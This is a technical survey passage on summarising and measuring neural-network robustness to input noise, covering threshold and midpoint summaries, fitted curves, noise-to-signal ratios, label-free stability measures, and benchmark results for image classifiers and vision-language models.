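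An ordinary area under the curve gives every noise level equal weight. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) does the same by drawing the severity of each simulated fault uniformly between 0 and 1. It does so because two models may have similar errors at full severity even though one began to deteriorate much earlier. An appendix gives mild faults more weight. The mean corruption error also averages over noise levels, but its five severities are unevenly spaced, so it isn't strictly an area.

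If you know how often each noise level occurs, you can weight the accuracy at each level by its frequency to get the expected accuracy in use. Suppose that 90% of the images have noise levels spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the rest are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The expected accuracy is then 78% for E and 86% for F. If the proportions are swapped, it is 62% for E and 54% for F.

### Thresholds and the midpoint

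A threshold summary gives the highest noise level at which performance stays above a set limit. Brown and colleagues recommend preferring models that tolerate larger disturbances before their performance falls below the limit. This summary is easy to act on. For example, if a task needs 80% accuracy, E is suitable only where the noise stays below 0.25.

The limit has to come from the task, because changing it can reverse the ranking. F has the higher threshold for any limit between about 61% and 90%, and E for any limit between 10% and 61%. A fixed limit also fails for models that perform poorly even without noise. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), which compares human and machine vision, uses the noise level that reduces accuracy to 50%. The paper notes that this method is hard to apply to observers who are very sensitive to noise, because it relies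 on good performance without noise.

The midpoint noise level adapts the limit to each model. Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022), in *Walking Noise*, define it as the noise level at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its maximum to its minimum, which is normally the accuracy of random guessing. With a maximum of 90% and a minimum of 10%, the halfway mark is 50%. To find the midpoint μ, they fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the measurements:

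accuracy = a_min + (a_max − a_min) / (1 + exp((σ − μ)/s)).

Here σ is the noise level, and a_max and a_min are the maximum and minimum accuracies. When σ equals μ, the exponential is 1 and the accuracy is halfway between a_max and a_min. The constant s sets the width of the fall, and a smaller s means a more sudden fall. Reporting s along with μ would distinguish E from F far better than μ alone. The fit uses repeated training runs and gives an error estimate for μ, an advantage over picking the measurement closest to the halfway mark.

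Psychologists use similar curves to describe how well people detect faint signals. *Learning to Observe* (2019) gives a form in which one constant is the guess rate and two others set the curve's position and slope. A threshold is the signal strength at which the curve reaches a chosen probability of detection.

Midpoints are comparable between networks only if the same noise level is equally strong relative to the values inside each one. Borras and colleagues added noise after every layer without scaling it to the values there. One simple network, trained without noise on the small photographs in CIFAR-10, had a midpoint of 0.33 with batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside the network, and 1.63 without it. Part of this fivefold difference may come from larger internal values in the network without batch normalisation, which would make the same noise relatively weaker.

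Some curves don't have the assumed shape. In one test, accuracy fell to a plateau as the noise increased, then fell again to chance. Borras and colleagues needed the sum of two logistic curves to describe it. If such a plateau lies near the halfway mark, a small random difference between runs can move the apparent midpoint from one end of the plateau to the other. In other networks, trained with noise at a single layer, accuracy never fell to chance. These had no usable midpoint, so the researchers reported the remaining accuracy instead.

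### From random noise to a fitted curve

To summarise the curve, Levene and Harris first take a trained network, add random Gaussian noise of level σ to the numeric inputs of the whole test set, and calculate the mean squared error. For classifiers they use the Brier score, which compares the predicted probabilities with the correct answer and runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (completely wrong). A classifier that gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.7 scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 on that example.

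Each new draw of noise gives a slightly different error, so they repeat the calculation many times, a procedure known as a Monte Carlo method. Their robustness measure is the smallest bound θ that satisfies

P(error ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α, with α = 0.05.

With 1,000 draws, θ would be roughly the 950th smallest error. It bounds the average error over the test set, so individual predictions can be much worse. θ is close to the mean error on a large test set, because the random effects mostly average out, but can be well above it on a very small one.

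They then divide θ by the clean error. A value of 2 means that the bound is twice the clean error. Repeating this at each noise level from 0 to 1 gives a robustness curve that starts near 1 and rises as the noise increases. To this they fit a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve often used for growth:

f(x) = d + (a − d) exp(−exp(−b(x − c))).

The curve rises from the level d towards the ceiling a. The growth rate b controls the steepness, and c is the inflection point, the noise level at which the curve rises fastest. Unlike a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve is asymmetric, with only 37% of its rise completed at the inflection point.

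Levene and Harris also mark a "knee", where the slow initial rise speeds up. On their fitted curves it lies at c − 0.96/b, where 7.3% of the rise is complete. For the MNIST digits, b is 4.54 and c is 0.40, so the knee is at a noise level of 0.19. Even 7.3% of the rise can be a large increase in error. At the knee of the curve for cancer deaths, the bound is 17.6 times the clean error. Levene and Harris therefore recommend the knee as a limit only for their three classification sets. For the two regression sets, they recommend the point where the bound doubles.

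The five data sets gave 14 curves, because the sets with several numeric inputs were tested with noise on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the values. R², the share of the variation that the fitted curve explains, ranges from 0.9932 to 0.9999, but it depends mostly on the large values at high noise. At zero noise, where the true value is 1, the fitted curve gives 0.63 for MNIST and 1.25 for cancer deaths, so limits read from the lower end of a fitted curve are approximate.

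### Does their index measure robustness?

To compare data sets, Levene and Harris remove a and d, so that every curve rises from 0 to 1 and only b and c matter. For each pair of curves, the index is the fraction of the noise range over which one lies at or below the other. For example, the rescaled curve for cancer deaths crosses the MNIST curve at about 0.05 and stays below it up to 1, which gives an index of 0.95. A data set's overall index is the average over its four comparisons, and a higher value is supposed to mean greater robustness.

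The table shows the results with noise on every numeric value. The two columns for noise level 1 follow from the published constants of the fitted curves.

| Data set | Overall index | Noise level at which the bound doubles | Bound at level 1 / clean error | Share of fitted rise completed at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths | 0.99 | 0.055 | 94 | 39% |
| Flu vaccination | 0.66 | 0.073 | 52 | 56% |
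| Breast cancer | 0.40 | 0.30 | 5.2 | 51% |
| Heart disease | 0.28 | above 1 | 1.9 | 78% |
| MNIST digits | 0.17 | 0.15 | 29 | 94% |

The index ranks cancer deaths as the most robust, although their error bound doubles earliest and rises furthest. Heart disease ranks fourth, although its bound has not doubled even at level 1. This happens because the index removes the vertical scale, so a curve that rises from 1 to 1.1 and one that rises from 1 to 100 become identical if they have the same b and c. The index therefore measures how early a curve approaches its ceiling, however high that ceiling is.

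For cancer deaths, the ceiling is also an extrapolation. The fitted curve levels off at 242 times the clean error but reaches only 94 times by the end of the test, so its low position after rescaling depends on an unmeasured part of the curve.

The doubling level isn't a fair way to rank these data sets either. The two regression sets have only 31 points each, and Levene and Harris tested the networks on the same points they had trained them on. As Brown and colleagues explain, this makes the error look lower than it would be on new data. When the clean error is too low, it takes less noise to double it, so the early doubling may be partly due to testing on the training points.

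The inputs also differ. The cancer network's only input is the calendar year, from 1990 to 2020. The standard deviation of those years is about nine, so a noise level of 0.055 shifts the year by about six months. In the heart disease data, Levene and Harris added noise to at most 9 of the 28 inputs, because they left categorical inputs unchanged.

The error on heart disease also had less room to grow. Its clean Brier score was 0.106, so even a completely wrong classifier would have had only 9.4 times the clean error, compared with 73 times for MNIST. One way to allow for this is to compare each classifier with a baseline that gives every class the same probability, which scores 0.25 with two classes and 0.45 with ten. Noise at level 1 removed about 37% of the classifier's advantage over this baseline for breast cancer, 69% for heart disease and 89% for MNIST. The order of these three matches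 the published ranking, but this comparison gives no support for the first places of the two regression sets.

Levene and Harris describe the regression sets as a proof of concept. Their bound and curves are useful without the index. The fitted b and c can describe the shape of a curve, but judging which network is more robust also requires the size of the error.

### Which summary to use

If the noise level varies in use and it is roughly known how often each level occurs, the weighted area is the best choice because it estimates how well the model will perform in use. An unweighted area is a reasonable substitute when only the range of noise levels is known, as long as that range is realistic. A safety requirement calls for a threshold, because a good average doesn't help if the model fails at a noise level it will certainly encounter.

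The midpoint is better suited to research on where networks break down, especially when the tasks have different chance levels. It is a poor guide to safe use, because a model halfway to chance is usually no longer good enough. A fitted curve helps when the measurements fluctuate or someone needs a value between two tested noise levels. It should not be used beyond the highest level tested, and its constants should be reported with the original measurements.

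Whichever summary researchers choose, they should publish the full curve. Readers can use it to calculate an area over another range or a threshold for another limit, but they can't reconstruct the curve from a mean of 70%. The curve also shows whether the measurements are close enough together. If an experimenter tested F only at noise intervals of 0.2 and joined the points with straight lines, F's mean accuracy would be 66% instead of 70%, while E's would stay at 70%. E would then appear more robust only because no measurement fell between 0.6 and 0.8, where F's accuracy collapses.

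## How much of the input noise reaches the output?

Noise changes a network's scores, and accuracy falls only when those changes are large enough to alter its decisions. For a classifier that uses a single weighted sum of its inputs, a short calculation gives the typical change in the score and the chance that the decision changes. The same calculation works approximately for deep networks, and it doesn't require labeled inputs.

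### A single weighted sum

Suppose that a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of the score

z = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where x is the input, w holds the weights and b is a constant. Now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every input value. The noise on input i changes the score by wᵢ times as much, which has variance s²wᵢ². The variances of independent changes add up, so the total change is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation

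s‖w‖₂ = s √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

Here ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean norm of the weights. Dividing by the size of the clean score gives the output NSR, in this case a ratio of amplitudes:

output NSR = s‖w‖₂ / |z|.

The decision changes if the noise pushes the score past zero. That takes a change of |z| in one particular direction, or 1/NSR standard deviations, so

P(changed decision) = Φ(−1 / output NSR),

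where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

For example, a model might have 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and a clean score of 2. The Euclidean norm of the weights is √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1, so noise of 0.5 on every input typically moves the score by 0.5.

| Noise per input (s) | Output NSR | Chance of a changed decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.003% (about 3 in 100,000) |
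| 1 | 0.5 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 2 | 31% |

Doubling the noise from 0.5 to 1 makes the decision about 700 times as likely to change. The chance of a change never exceeds 50%, because even very strong noise only makes the sign of the score random.

In the worst case, as in the earlier example of an attacker, the changes don't cancel out. If every input can move by up to e in whichever direction does the most harm, input i contributes e|wᵢ|. The ratio becomes

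e‖w‖₁ / |z|, where ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|,

and the decision can change once this ratio reaches 1. In the example, the absolute weights add up to 100, so a coordinated change of only 0.02 per input brings the score from 2 to 0.

Two classifiers can be equally vulnerable in the worst case and still respond very differently to random noise. Suppose a second classifier has 100 weights of size 1 and 9,900 weights of zero. Its absolute weights also add up to 100, but their Euclidean norm is 10. If its clean score is also 2, random noise of 0.5 gives an output NSR of 2.5 and a 34% chance of changing the decision, compared with 0.003% for the first classifier.

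The formula for random noise also assumes that the noise on each input is independent. A fault that shifts every input by the same random amount moves the score by s times the absolute value of the sum of the weights. If all 10,000 weights in the example were positive, a shared error of 0.5 would typically move the score by 50, but if half were negative, it wouldn't move the score at all. In *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks*, Semenova, Larger and Brunner (2021) derive a similar contrast between shared and independent noise inside analog chips.

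### From one sum to a deep network

Many deep networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive value unchanged and replace a negative value with zero. For a given input, each unit is therefore either on or off. As long as the noise doesn't switch any of them, every layer only multiplies and adds, and each output is a single weighted sum of the inputs. The weights depend on the input, because different inputs turn on different units.

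With more than two classes, the decision depends on the gap between the highest score and each other score. The formulas then apply to the difference between two scores and the difference between their weights.

The Jacobian J is the table of all these weights, with one row per output and one column per input. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, show that weak Gaussian noise changes the outputs by an expected squared distance of about

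s² ‖J‖²,

where ‖J‖², the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squares of all the entries. For a single output, this is the square of s‖w‖₂. The formula also works for world models, networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. In *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026), an estimate from the Jacobian and one from small changes to the input were both lower in every task for the networks trained with noise.

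The approximation fails when noise switches units on or off. For example, in a network with one input x and the score z = 0.2 − ReLU(x − 1), the unit is off at x = 0.5, so the Jacobian is zero and the formula predicts that noise never changes the decision. But the score becomes negative, which changes the decision, when x exceeds 1.2, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 pushes x that far 8% of the time. The formula can also overestimate the effect when noise switches a unit off, because the unit then stops passing on the noise.

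Ma and Liang (2020), in *Improve Robustness of DNN for ECG Signal Classification*, use the approximation on the condition that the noise does not significantly change which units are on. Novak and colleagues counted how often units switched on or off along paths through the space of possible inputs. In a network trained on MNIST digits, switches were rarer near the training images than away from them, so the approximation should work best for mild noise on inputs similar to the training images. However, even moderate noise on each value can move the whole input a long way. Noise of 0.5 on each of an input's 10,000 values moves the input a distance of about 50.

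In *Enhance CNN Robustness Against Noises for Classification of 12-Lead ECG*, Ma and Liang (2020) tested a network that classified heart recordings scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Its accuracy hardly changed under random noise of up to 0.2 but fell sharply beyond 0.4, which they suggest may be because the approximation no longer held. The sharp fall is weak evidence for that, because an exactly linear classifier also fails suddenly. In the example above, a fourfold increase in noise raised the chance of a changed decision from 0.003% to 16%.

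### A training penalty based on the noise-to-signal ratio

Ma and Liang also used the ratio to train networks that classify electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. For a training example whose true class y has the score z_y and local weights w_y, they add the penalty

β log(1 + R), where R = e‖w_y‖₁ / |z_y|.

Here e is 1, the largest signal amplitude, and β controls the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies only to examples that the network already classifies correctly. The rest of the training objective pulls the true class's score towards 1 and the others towards 0, so the network can't reduce R by adding a large constant to every score.

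Ma and Liang call R a noise-to-signal ratio, but it is the worst-case ratio derived above. A small R also limits the effect of random noise, because the Euclidean norm of the weights can't exceed the sum of their absolute values. But this limit is loose, as the two classifiers with equal sums showed.

In *A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, Ma and Liang (2021) compared this penalty with plain training and with a penalty on the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, which corresponds to random noise. The table gives their results on the MIT-BIH dataset, where each input is a single heartbeat of 187 values that belongs to one of five categories. The random noise was uniform, so "up to 0.1" means each value changed by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1. For the worst case, an algorithm searched for the most harmful change within the same limit.

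| Network and test | Plain | NSR penalty | Jacobian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, clean | 92.2% | 90.0% | 87.2% |
| Random noise up to 0.1 | 89.7% | 88.8% | 86.3% |
| Random noise up to 0.3 | 69.4% | 79.6% | 83.1% |
| Worst case up to 0.1 | 0.0% | 73.4% | 38.5% |
| Convolutional, clean | 93.8% | 93.3% | 88.5% |
| Random noise up to 0.1 | 92.0% | 91.1% | 87.8% |
| Random noise up to 0.3 | 74.3% | 72.5% | 85.7% |
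| Worst case up to 0.1 | 0.0% | 72.4% | 50.1% |

Both plain networks were about 90% accurate under random noise of up to 0.1, but always wrong when an attacker chose the changes within the same limit. The formulas imply a large gap, because with 187 equal weights, the worst-case change in a score is about 24 times the typical change from uniform noise.

The two penalties also differ as expected from their formulas. The NSR penalty gave the best worst-case results, and the Jacobian penalty the best results under strong random noise. With the Jacobian penalty, the networks kept 95% and 97% of their clean accuracy under noise of up to 0.3, compared with 75% and 79% after plain training, but their clean accuracy was about five points lower. Under strong random noise, the NSR penalty helped the fully connected network but slightly harmed the convolutional one.

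Ma and Liang summarise the random-noise results over noise levels from 0 to 0.1, where plain training performs best for both networks. If the range were extended to 0.3, plain training would give the fully connected network its lowest mean accuracy, at 83.9%, compared with 85.5% for the Jacobian penalty and 86.3% for the NSR penalty.

The NSR penalty did much better against random noise on CPSC2018, a smaller set of longer recordings in nine categories. With noise of up to 0.3, it raised accuracy from 56.7% to 78.2%, which is 97 more of the 450 test recordings classified correctly. Accuracy on clean recordings also rose, from 79.6% to 83.3%, but that is only 17 more recordings and could partly be chance.

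The exact size of the gains is uncertain. With β at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the fully connected network's worst-case accuracy on separate MIT-BIH data was 42%, 67%, 48%, 73% and 59%, respectively. These jumps suggest that chance in training affects the results, and Ma and Liang chose the best of nine settings. Still, even the worst setting reached 40%, while the plainly trained network scored zero on the test data.

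### Measures that need no labels

The simplest measure that needs no labels is how often noise changes a network's prediction. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-P to measure this, using image sequences with small changes such as faint noise, slight rotation or a shift of one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the share of frames whose predicted class differs from that of the previous frame or, in noise sequences, from that of the clean image. For the classifier ResNet-18, it was 15.6% when the images gradually changed scale.

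When the comparison is with the clean image, the flip probability also sets a limit on the loss of accuracy. An answer that stays the same can't become wrong, so

|A0 − Ax| ≤ flip probability.

The loss is usually smaller than this limit, because some flips correct a mistake or replace one wrong answer with another.

To compare networks, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each flip probability by AlexNet's and average the results over ten types of change. Their seven networks fall in almost the same order by this mean flip rate as by mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Only VGG-19 and ResNet-18 change places, as VGG-19 has a lower flip rate (66.9 against 72.8) but a higher corruption error (88.9 against 84.7). The flip rate's rank correlation with relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean errors, is only 0.04. AlexNet, for example, flips more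 often than five of the other six networks but has the lowest relative mCE. In this small group, networks with lower flip rates tend to be more accurate on corrupted images, but they don't tend to lose less accuracy to corruption.

Counting flips misses score changes that almost alter the answer. Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, also measure these. They add Gaussian noise to the inputs, average the resulting changes over all the class scores, and calculate the variance of that average across images and noise draws. In this output variance, a rise in one class's score cancels a fall in another's, even though such opposite changes are especially likely to alter the decision.

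Among convolutional networks of many sizes trained on part of CIFAR-10, the logarithm of output variance had a correlation of 0.97 with the logarithm of test loss. Test loss is a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes most. The test images were clean, so the result shows that networks with lower output variance handle new images better, but it doesn't show whether they lose less accuracy under noise. In another comparison, of VGG and ResNet networks with accuracies of up to 87%, the correlation was 0.65.

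The norm of the Jacobian did worse in that comparison. Its correlation was 0.41 when Forouzesh and colleagues calculated the norm from the class scores and 0.12 when they used the class probabilities. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, flattens out when a network is confident. With two classes, a small change in the gap between the scores moves a probability of 50% about 25 times as far as one of 99%. A network that is confidently wrong therefore looks very stable when the norm is calculated from probabilities.

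Novak and colleagues found instead that the Jacobian of the probabilities was more predictive. They tested thousands of fully connected networks and found that a lower norm went with a smaller gap between training and test accuracy on all their image sets. The different networks and measure of success may explain the disagreement. They also saw the effect of confident mistakes on single images. Most images with the very highest norms were misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones.

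Output variance also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing every class score by 10 leaves all decisions unchanged but makes the output variance 100 times smaller. Output NSR stays the same, because its numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, compared label-free measures directly with the loss of accuracy. A vision foundation model turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs can use to classify the image or estimate distances in it. Each embedding can be treated as an arrow of length 1. Liu and colleagues wanted to measure how far these arrows spread out when an image undergoes a range of changes, and they set five requirements:

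1. The measure lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means less robustness.
2. Testing a wider range of changes never lowers it.
3. It is 0 if every changed image has the same embedding as the original.
4. It is 1 if some set of the embeddings adds up to zero, as when they point evenly in all directions.
5. Rotating all the embeddings together doesn't affect it.

They considered three measures. The first is (1 − c)/2, where c is the smallest cosine similarity between any two embeddings. The second is half the largest distance between two embeddings, which equals the square root of the first. The third, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings. For three embeddings 120 degrees apart, which add up to zero, the measures give 0.75, 0.87 and 1, so only DivergenceRadius meets the fourth requirement. It also meets the other four. In practice the choice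 made little difference, because none of the changes they tested spread the embeddings that far.

Liu and colleagues then applied nine kinds of change, including Gaussian noise, blur and JPEG compression, to two sets of photographs. For each of two classifiers on each set, they compared the average spread of the embeddings with the average drop in accuracy. The correlations were between 0.89 and 0.94, and almost the same for cosine similarity and DivergenceRadius. However, for one classifier on ImageNet, defocus blur gave the largest radius but reduced accuracy by 8.3 points, less than the 9.4 points for glass blur.

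Each of these correlations is computed from nine points and compares the effects of different image changes on one classifier. The correlations are good evidence that the measure can identify which changes will harm a given model most. Liu and colleagues also use the measure to compare models, and conclude that vision transformers are more robust than ResNets of similar size. They didn't check that conclusion against how much accuracy each model lost, and the ImageNet-P results are a reason for caution.

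### The constant classifier

A classifier that always answers "cat" is useless, but it gets a perfect score of zero on output variance, Jacobian, flip probability and DivergenceRadius. The coin-tossing classifier showed a similar flaw in the performance drop rate, but readers could check that rate against the clean accuracy, which label-free measures don't provide.

Training for stability alone can produce a nearly constant classifier. Liu and colleagues adjusted OpenAI's foundation model CLIP to give similar embeddings for original and JPEG-compressed images. With no other requirement, the average DivergenceRadius fell from 0.08 to 0.01, but accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.4% to 0.16%, barely above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. When they also required the embeddings of uncompressed images to stay close to their values before the adjustment, the radius was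 0.06 and accuracy was 68.0%.

Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing only networks that have learned the task. Novak and colleagues mostly restricted their comparisons to networks that classified every training image correctly, and Forouzesh and colleagues required a training loss near zero. A constant classifier meets neither condition. But a network can meet them by memorising wrong labels, and Forouzesh and colleagues acknowledge that output variance can't fully reflect the resulting errors.

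Dividing by the size of the signal still gives a constant classifier a perfect ratio. If all the weights are zero and b is 2, the score is always 2 and the output NSR is zero. The spread of the clean scores across different inputs would be a better denominator, because a constant classifier has no spread and its ratio would be undefined. Ma and Liang's training method also avoids the problem, because the penalty is only one part of the objective and a constant classifier would do badly on the rest.

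For flip probability, a single labelled test on clean data is enough. Rearranging the limit given above,

Ax ≥ A0 − flip probability.

A network with a clean accuracy of 92% that changes 4% of its answers under noise is still at least 88% accurate. A constant classifier never changes its answer, but with ten equally common classes the same subtraction guarantees an accuracy of only 10%. Engineers can add noise to unlabelled images from the place where the network will be used and count how many answers change. The guarantee holds for those images only if the network's clean accuracy on them is as high as it was in the labelled test.

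## How much accuracy do image and speech models lose as noise grows?

On ImageNet-C, the standard test of corrupted photographs, a typical image classifier from 2015 loses about half its accuracy. The best classifiers of the next few years lost about an eighth, and a network from 2025 probably loses less than a twentieth. The loss also depends heavily on the kind of damage. Some current models do well on very dark pictures but badly on warped ones. In two recent tests of speech recognisers, the number of extra errors roughly doubled with each additional 5 dB of noise.

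### ImageNet-C from AlexNet to ResNet-50

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to ImageNet's validation images. This produced 75 corrupted versions of the set.

| Group | Types of corruption |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

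Hendrycks and Dietterich corrupt only the test images. They discourage training on the 15 corruptions because the benchmark should measure how well a network handles corruptions absent from its training data. They provide four other corruptions, including speckle noise and spatter on the lens, for researchers who need to adjust their methods. They saved all the corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so even the images in the noise tests are slightly compressed.

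"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" (2019) tested image classifiers from AlexNet (2012) to ResNet-50 (2015). Between those two networks, the error rate on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%. The mean corruption error (mCE), which compares a network's errors on corrupted images with AlexNet's, fell from 100 to 76.7. But relative mCE, which compares how much accuracy a network loses when images are corrupted with how much AlexNet loses, rose slightly, from 100 to 105. ResNet-50 made fewer errors on corrupted images mainly because it already made fewer errors on clean ones.

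*Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) gives ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C as 39.0%, 37 points below its clean accuracy. Together with ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7, this implies that AlexNet was right on only about 20% of the corrupted images, some 36 points below its own clean accuracy. The two networks therefore lost almost the same number of points, but as a share of clean accuracy, the loss was about 64% for AlexNet and 49% for ResNet-50.

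The improvement also varied between corruptions and was much smaller for noise than for changes in brightness. ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images and 43% fewer on images with altered brightness. It made only 17% to 20% fewer errors on the three types of noise and 11% fewer on frosted-glass blur.

Some other designs did reduce the accuracy loss itself. DenseNet-121's error rate on clean images (25.6%) was higher than ResNet-50's, but its mCE (73.4) and relative mCE (92.8) were lower. Larger networks did better still, with ResNeXt-101 reaching a relative mCE of 80.1. These networks also trained only on ImageNet, so the gains came from their design and size.

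### Larger training sets and later networks

More training data brought the next large improvement. In *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, Orhan (2019) compared a network trained only on ImageNet with one of the same architecture that had first trained on about a billion Instagram photographs with unreliable labels. The extra photographs raised clean accuracy by only 2.9 points but lowered mCE by 14.9.

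| Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 76.1% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| ResNeXt-101 | none | 79.3% | 66.6 | 91.1 |
| ResNeXt-101, same size | about 1 billion from Instagram | 82.2% | 51.7 | 65.6 |
| ResNeXt-101, largest | about 1 billion from Instagram | 85.4% | 45.7 | 61.8 |

Relative mCE also fell, so the Instagram-trained network was not only more accurate on clean images but also lost less accuracy when images were corrupted. Enlarging that network to 829 million weights lowered mCE by only another 6 points.

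In Noisy Student, a method developed by Xie and colleagues, a trained network labels images from a pool of 300 million that have no human labels. A second network, at least as large as the first, trains on those images and on ImageNet while the program distorts the images and randomly switches off parts of the network. The second network then relabels the images to train a third, and so on.

Noisy Student raised EfficientNet-L2's accuracy on clean images from 85.5% to 88.4% and its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 66.6% to 77.8%. The loss between the two therefore shrank from 18.9 points to 10.6, and mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 42.5 to 28.3. Because Noisy Student adds both images and distortions, we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the images alone.

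The size of the test images also affects accuracy. When Xie and colleagues used ImageNet-C images 224 pixels wide instead of 299, the accuracy of ordinary EfficientNet-L2 dropped from 66.6% to 62.6%. Differences of a few points between papers may therefore come from the image size and not the network.

Wang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing several dozen networks with the same program. BEiTv2-L did best, with an mCE of 28.6. It has 304 million weights and was first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger edition of ImageNet. Its accuracy was 87.4% on clean images and 77.8% on corrupted ones, almost the same as Noisy Student's. The amount of training data isn't enough to predict robustness, since ViT-H/14, which has twice as many weights and was first trained on the far larger collection Laion2b, had an mCE of 39.8.

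A larger network is not necessarily more robust to noise. Wang and colleagues found that mean corruption error (mCE) fell steadily as networks grew to about 100 million weights, but very little beyond that. Their networks also differed in design and training, so the trend describes only the models they chose, and a larger network with better training might not follow it.

One such network may be DINOv3, which has 7 billion weights and learned from images without labels. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a simple classifier, trained on the network's output while the network itself was kept fixed, was 88.4% accurate on clean images and scored 19.6 on ImageNet-C, the lowest of the nine networks compared. If that score is an mCE on the usual AlexNet scale, the average error is about 15%, less than four points above the clean error. If it is a plain error rate, the loss is eight points, still smaller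 than Noisy Student's.

The same comparison shows that clean accuracy no longer predicts robustness well. SigLIP 2, which was trained on images with text, had slightly higher accuracy on clean images (89.1%) than DINOv3, but it also had a higher corruption error on ImageNet-C (30.0). In the 2019 results, networks with similar clean accuracy had fairly similar corruption errors.

### Models that answer questions about images

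VLM-RobustBench, a March 2026 benchmark by Saxena and colleagues, tests how well vision-language models handle damaged pictures. It covers 11 models with 4 to 30 billion weights from four families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3.

The benchmark contains 49 kinds of change. It applies 42 of them at low, medium and high severity and the other seven, such as mirroring the picture or removing its colour, at a single strength, for a total of 133 settings. Each model answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which mostly test perception, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which require knowledge and reasoning. Saxena and colleagues average their main results over nine models that answered directly and report separately on two that write out their reasoning first.

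Most mild changes did little harm. On MMBench, 80% of the low-severity results were no more than one point below clean accuracy, compared with 25% at high severity. The table gives the average losses for some of the most harmful changes.

| Change | Severity | Points lost on MMBench | Points lost on MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging the picture | high | 30.7 | 8.7 |
| Elastic distortion | high | 25.3 | 8.6 |
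| Zoom blur | high | 11.7 | 9.0 |
| Turning the picture upside down | single strength | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Inverting the colours | single strength | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Glass blur | low | 8.1 | 5.5 |

Enlarging the image reduced accuracy the most for every model on MMBench, by 26 to 34 points. Reducing the brightness to a tenth lowered accuracy by an average of only 1.6 points. A separate breakdown in the paper puts the loss from darkening at 4.0 points for the Qwen models, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that only about 3% of their answers changed from right to wrong. By either figure, making the image very dark reduced accuracy less than mild glass blur did. Strong JPEG compression lowered the accuracy of the Qwen and InternVL models by less than one point.

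### Is noise less harmful than spatial change?

Saxena and colleagues conclude that current models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". Changes that move or resample pixels caused about two thirds of the losses above 10 points on MMBench and all of them on MMMU-Pro. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that this is because most of these models divide a picture into small square patches before processing it. Warping changes the pattern inside each patch, while changing the brightness preserves it.

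The evidence that the models tolerate noise is weaker because most of the benchmark's noise was mild. Even at the "high" setting, the Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of only 0.10, which is between the two mildest severity levels in ImageNet-C, and the impulse noise affected 8% of pixels, less than at ImageNet-C's middle level.

Shot noise is the exception. If VLM-RobustBench and ImageNet-C define its strength setting the same way, the strongest version in VLM-RobustBench matches the fourth of ImageNet-C's five severities. That version lowered MMBench accuracy by an average of 8.5 points, slightly more than mild glass blur did. The loss was 5.1 points for Qwen, 5.6 for Molmo, 12.4 for InternVL and 12.9 for Gemma. So these models do lose accuracy when noise is strong enough.

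The glass-blur result also has a simpler explanation than a general weakness to mild spatial changes. Glass blur usually swaps nearby pixels and then smooths the image. VLM-RobustBench lists only the smoothing strength as changing with severity. If so, the swapped pixels would stay sharp at low severity, and stronger smoothing would hide them at higher severity. That fits the losses, which fell as severity rose, from 7.0 to 5.6 and 4.1 points for Qwen and from 9.8 to 8.3 and 7.1 for InternVL.

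A stronger setting of a corruption did less harm than a weaker one in 30% of the combinations of model and corruption on MMBench, and in 56% on MMMU-Pro. Saxena and colleagues take this as evidence that how severe a corruption looks is a poor guide to how difficult it is for a model. But they counted a difference of even one question as a reversal, and most mild corruptions had almost no effect, so many of these reversals could be due to chance.

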